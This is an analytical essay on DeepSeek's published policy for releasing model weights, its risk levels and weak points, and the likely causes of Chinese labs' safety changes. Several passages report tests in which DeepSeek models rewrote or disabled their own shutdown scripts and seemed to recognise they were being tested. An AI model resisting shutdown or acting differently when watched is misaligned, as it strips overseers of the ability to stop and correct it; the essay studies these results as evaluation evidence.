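On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing what it calls systemic risk. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available on a given route reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

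It then places the model in one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the most capable models of any kind. A red line in this policy is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers intolerable.

| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard evaluation |
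| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the distance to the red lines, apply strict protections, test without outside filters, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analyse the distance to the red lines and document a margin of safety, or keep the weights private |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking could therefore be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. This is sensible because K3's hacking ability differed so much from its general ability.

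The tests without outside filters are probably the best part of the policy, because they show what someone who downloaded the model could get from it. At L2, the policy also gives priority to protections that keep working after release, which favours filtered training data over separate filters. The published accounts of the policy include no promise to test the model after someone has deliberately retrained it to stop refusing.

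DeepSeek approves downloads and its paid service separately. If it judges the remaining risk of a release unacceptable, it won't go ahead with that release. It may delay the model, substitute another version or limit some abilities, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. It may still offer the model through its website and API. According to the document, as quoted in Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions. DeepSeek had not named any model it would hold back.

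An outsider will be able to check some of this. DeepSeek says it will publish a model card with every general-purpose model, confirming that it followed the policy, summarising the test results (including outside tests) and giving its reasons for the release. If a card is missing or gives no reasons, DeepSeek will have broken its promise.

### Weak points in the policy

The levels depend on what competitors publish. Let c be a new DeepSeek model's ability in one risk area, O the ability of the strongest open-weight model and F the ability of the frontier model. The new model is L1 if c < O, L2 if O ≤ c < F, and L3 if c ≥ F. If c is 70, O is 65 and F is 80, the model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 72, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is as dangerous as before.

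K3.1 Pro may already have had this effect. If DeepSeek used the benchmark on which K3.1 Pro came within 3 points of Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 marked the frontier, L2 would be only 3 points wide, so nearly every model below the frontier would count as L1. Other developers could make this worse by adopting the same rule, because each release one of them approved would lower the standard for the rest.

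This design is defensible because a model weaker than one that anybody can already download adds little risk. DeepSeek also says it will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk, which is the right response to many small increases. However, the accounts of the policy don't give a cumulative total that would stop an L1 release.

L3 looks much stricter, but it depends on a margin that DeepSeek documents internally. The policy gives no size for the margin, and according to Actualno, it bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Expert judgement may be the best option for loss of control, which has no agreed test, but relying on it means two honest teams could look at the same results and disagree about whether to publish.

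The decisions at DeepSeek are made by an ethics committee whose members all work for the company. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it both supervises the policy and carries it out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates these two jobs. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code calls for oversight by a supervisory committee of the management body or by independent bodies, and for someone to assure that body that the process works. At OpenAI, a board committee can reverse a release decision.

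No outsider has a comparable veto at DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 67.4% of the company, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, so other shareholders probably couldn't overrule him either. If he wanted to publish an L3 model, the only internal obstacle would be a committee of his employees.

### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

A week before the policy, on 25 November, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published an assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the version of DeepSeek's flagship released on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the fee didn't depend on them.

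These are good terms, and the report contains at least one result unfavorable to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in tests without added guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote in 40% of the relevant cases the script meant to shut it down. Concordia stressed that this happened in scripted tests and not in live use. It also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, and that its safety had improved substantially since the April version.

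Fangcun had tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October without money or special access from the company. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, that model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when the instructions told it to allow shutdown. The models and tests differ, so the closeness of 39% and 40% may be a coincidence. But Concordia was paid and still reported about as much trouble as Fangcun, which is mild evidence that payment didn't soften its findings. Concordia also has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, as Báo Mới notes, and may want more work from it.

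The assessment came out 104 days after DeepSeek published the model, too late to affect the release and long after the six weeks or so in which interest in a new open model is usually highest. Concordia also warned that people with enough technical skill could get around the improved safeguards. So the report is evidence that DeepSeek has become more willing to let outsiders publish bad news about it, but DeepSeek did not make the August release depend on an outside test.

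Even the improvements since April may not mean that the risk is lower. Fangcun said that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that someone was testing it. A Fudan University study found the same ability in several leading Chinese and Western models, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). If newer models are better at recognising tests, some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

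The assessment also shows how much a model's level under DeepSeek's new policy could depend on the choice of test. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026) reports that Concordia put V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas it tested, which would make it L1 in each. But OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가* reports that V4 Pro scored 83.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software flaws, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.1. If Fable 5 marked the frontier, V4 Pro would be L3 for cyberattacks.

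Concordia is probably closer to the truth. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces DeepSeek's comparison table, which lists Fable 5 "w/ fallback". This probably means a weaker model answered when Fable 5's filters blocked a request, which would lower Fable 5's score on a hacking test. Fable 5 is also a limited version of the more capable Mythos. Even so, a developer that wanted to publish could choose the comparison that suited it.

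### What might have caused the changes

An assessor who knows why a developer changed can better predict whether the change will last. Each likely cause would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Possible cause | Timing it predicts | Wording it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government signals | Changes soon after official statements, in the areas officials named | Terms from Chinese rules and frameworks |
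| EU law | Changes after enforcement began in August 2026 | The AI Act's "systemic risk" and the risks in the EU code |
| Peer example | Developers change one after another | Methods from a competitor's framework |
| Reputation | Changes after bad publicity or before raising money | Reassurance for buyers, investors and the public |
| Income from selling access | Closure once a model is good enough to sell | Little about safety |

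#### Chinese government signals

The timing fits this explanation well. Commerce officials met Alibaba in July to discuss limits on foreign access to its best models. In September, the third version of China's AI safety framework warned that the most powerful models could get around safeguards and resist shutdown, according to Actualno. The draft export ban on attack tools followed in October, and in early November the government warned that advanced models showed signs of escaping human control. Alibaba then kept its flagship's weights private, Tencent cut Hy4's hacking functions, and Concordia published the assessment DeepSeek had commissioned, which covered loss of control.

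Moonshot fits less well, because it must have started filtering K3.1 Pro's training data before the October draft. The signals also conflicted. Beijing was still accusing Anthropic of alarmism in early autumn, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. Premier Li Qiang praised open source at a conference in Wuzhen in early November. Colville reports that a DeepSeek researcher said at the same conference that the company was exploring limits on some of its models' abilities. DeepSeek was therefore considering restrictions at least a month before its policy appeared.

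Some of the policy's wording is distinctively Chinese. DeepSeek calls its committee a science and technology ethics committee, and China's 2023 rules on ethics review require such committees to have at least seven members. It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to an earlier version of the government's framework, so developers may have helped write the government signals they later followed.

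#### EU law

DeepSeek's four risk areas nearly match those in the safety chapter of the EU code, which are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek leaves out only radiological and nuclear risks. "Systemic risk" is also the AI Act's term, and the model card's reasons for release resemble the justification that the code calls for. L3 has a European parallel too. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter wrote that the Act's definition depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

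This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had read the code when it wrote the policy, but much weaker evidence that it wrote the policy for fear of European fines. The code had been public since July 2025, and anyone drafting a framework would have found it a convenient model. DeepSeek also left out the most burdensome parts, such as separate oversight. The timing is compatible with EU pressure, since the AI Office sent its first requests in August, but a gap of more than three months proves little. European law also doesn't explain why three other companies made changes that mainly concerned hacking.

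#### Peer example

Developers changed their conduct one after another. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August and published a framework with Concordia for open-weight models in September. Tencent had hired outside testers by early November, and DeepSeek's outside assessment followed three weeks later. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* describes outside testing as increasingly common among Chinese laboratories.

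DeepSeek's policy shares several ideas with the Z.ai framework, including staged release and attention to risks that build up across many models. Concordia worked on that framework and then tested DeepSeek's model, so it is the most likely to have passed these ideas on. The term "red line" is weak evidence of influence, since companies' international commitments in Seoul in May 2024 already encouraged them to identify such lines, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. The example of American companies can't explain much of the timing. According to 程, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they would slow down two days before DeepSeek published its policy. Those announcements came too late to have prompted a 12-page document.

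#### Reputation

DeepSeek had recently received some bad publicity. In October, CrowdStrike linked its models to an espionage campaign in 14 countries, and Fangcun published its shutdown results. A company worried about its reputation might well respond with an outside assessment and a policy.

The fund-raising version of this explanation is weaker. In September 2025 DIGITIMES quoted an expert who said American developers publish risk reports partly to support fund-raising, whereas Chinese developers kept quiet to protect market confidence. But DeepSeek had already closed a round of about $15 billion by the time Ynet reported on the Concordia assessment, so it didn't need the policy to win over those investors.

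DeepSeek had been testing for severe risks for at least a year before it published anything. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported internal tests in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the matter. So part of what changed in 2026 was disclosure, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't show that DeepSeek had become more careful.

#### Income from selling access

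Alibaba's behaviour fits this explanation best. It kept the flagship on its own servers, where customers have to pay, but TechNode reported on 4 December that it had openly released a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Small free models attract software developers, and the company earns money by charging them for the large closed one. But a company with safety concerns might make the same split, since small models are usually less dangerous.

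The explanation doesn't fit Moonshot or Tencent, because both published their weights and made their models slightly worse at something customers might pay for. It remains only a possibility for DeepSeek. The policy allows a model to stay on sale when its weights stay private, so a future decision to withhold weights might be profitable as well as cautious.

Government signals were probably the main reason these companies turned their attention to hacking. The EU code and the Z.ai framework probably influenced the content of DeepSeek's policy more than its decision to adopt one, and Alibaba had a good commercial reason for its decision regardless of what officials wanted. None of the accounts describes a customer who demanded any of these changes.

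### How closing a model restores contracts

A developer that stops publishing weights regains contracts with its users. If DeepSeek kept its next flagship model private, everyone who used it would need an account or an agreement. Customers could threaten to cancel, and DeepSeek would lose income if they did. The answers to two of the four questions, those on dependence and leaving, would then be a clearer yes than they are for a model that people run for free.

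Closing a model makes commercial pressure possible again, but customers might use that pressure to ask for the weights. Inc. Russia points out that companies that must keep confidential data on their own computers could move to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. A bank in that position would press DeepSeek to publish its weights out of sincere concern for the security of the bank's own data. An assessor therefore still has to ask what the customers want.

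### Evidence that would count as proof

An observation is good evidence of changed conduct if it is much more likely from a developer that has changed than from one that hasn't. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a developer is as likely to have changed as not. If 90% of developers that had changed would publish a safety policy, but so would 60% of those that hadn't, seeing a policy should raise the assessor's confidence that the developer has changed only from 50% to 60%. If 30% of those that had changed would at some point hold back a valuable model to their own detriment, but only 3% of the others would, seeing that should raise it from 50% to 91%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an act that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence than a document.

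To show that its conduct has changed, a developer has to give up something of value. If DeepSeek withheld the weights of an L3 model and earned more by selling access to it, the assessor would learn little. DeepSeek would be more convincing if it kept the model off its paid service too, or kept the weights private while losing users to a competitor's open model. Delaying a release would also count if DeepSeek announced the reason beforehand and an outside tester confirmed that it had fixed the problem before release.

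Smaller signs of change are also worth recording. DeepSeek could show an outside tester the margin of safety for an L3 model before publishing the weights, classify a model as L3 when a more favourable benchmark would have made it L2, or keep the stricter treatment after a competitor's release had lowered the level. Publishing an L3 model's weights with a card that gave no reasons would count heavily against DeepSeek.

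The Chinese government's final export rules may also help show why Moonshot filtered its model. If the rules drop the ban on attack tools and Moonshot still filters its next model, fear of the ban can't be the whole explanation. If Moonshot instead stops filtering, that fear was probably most of the explanation.

Lower risk needs separate proof, because a sincere developer can still publish a more dangerous model than its last one. The most useful test would be to remove the refusals from successive models and give each the same attack tasks. If K3.1 Pro's successor scored below 81 on Moonshot's benchmark, and an outside tester found a similar fall on tasks Moonshot hadn't seen, the new model would be less useful to attackers, though copies of K3.1 Pro would remain as capable as before.
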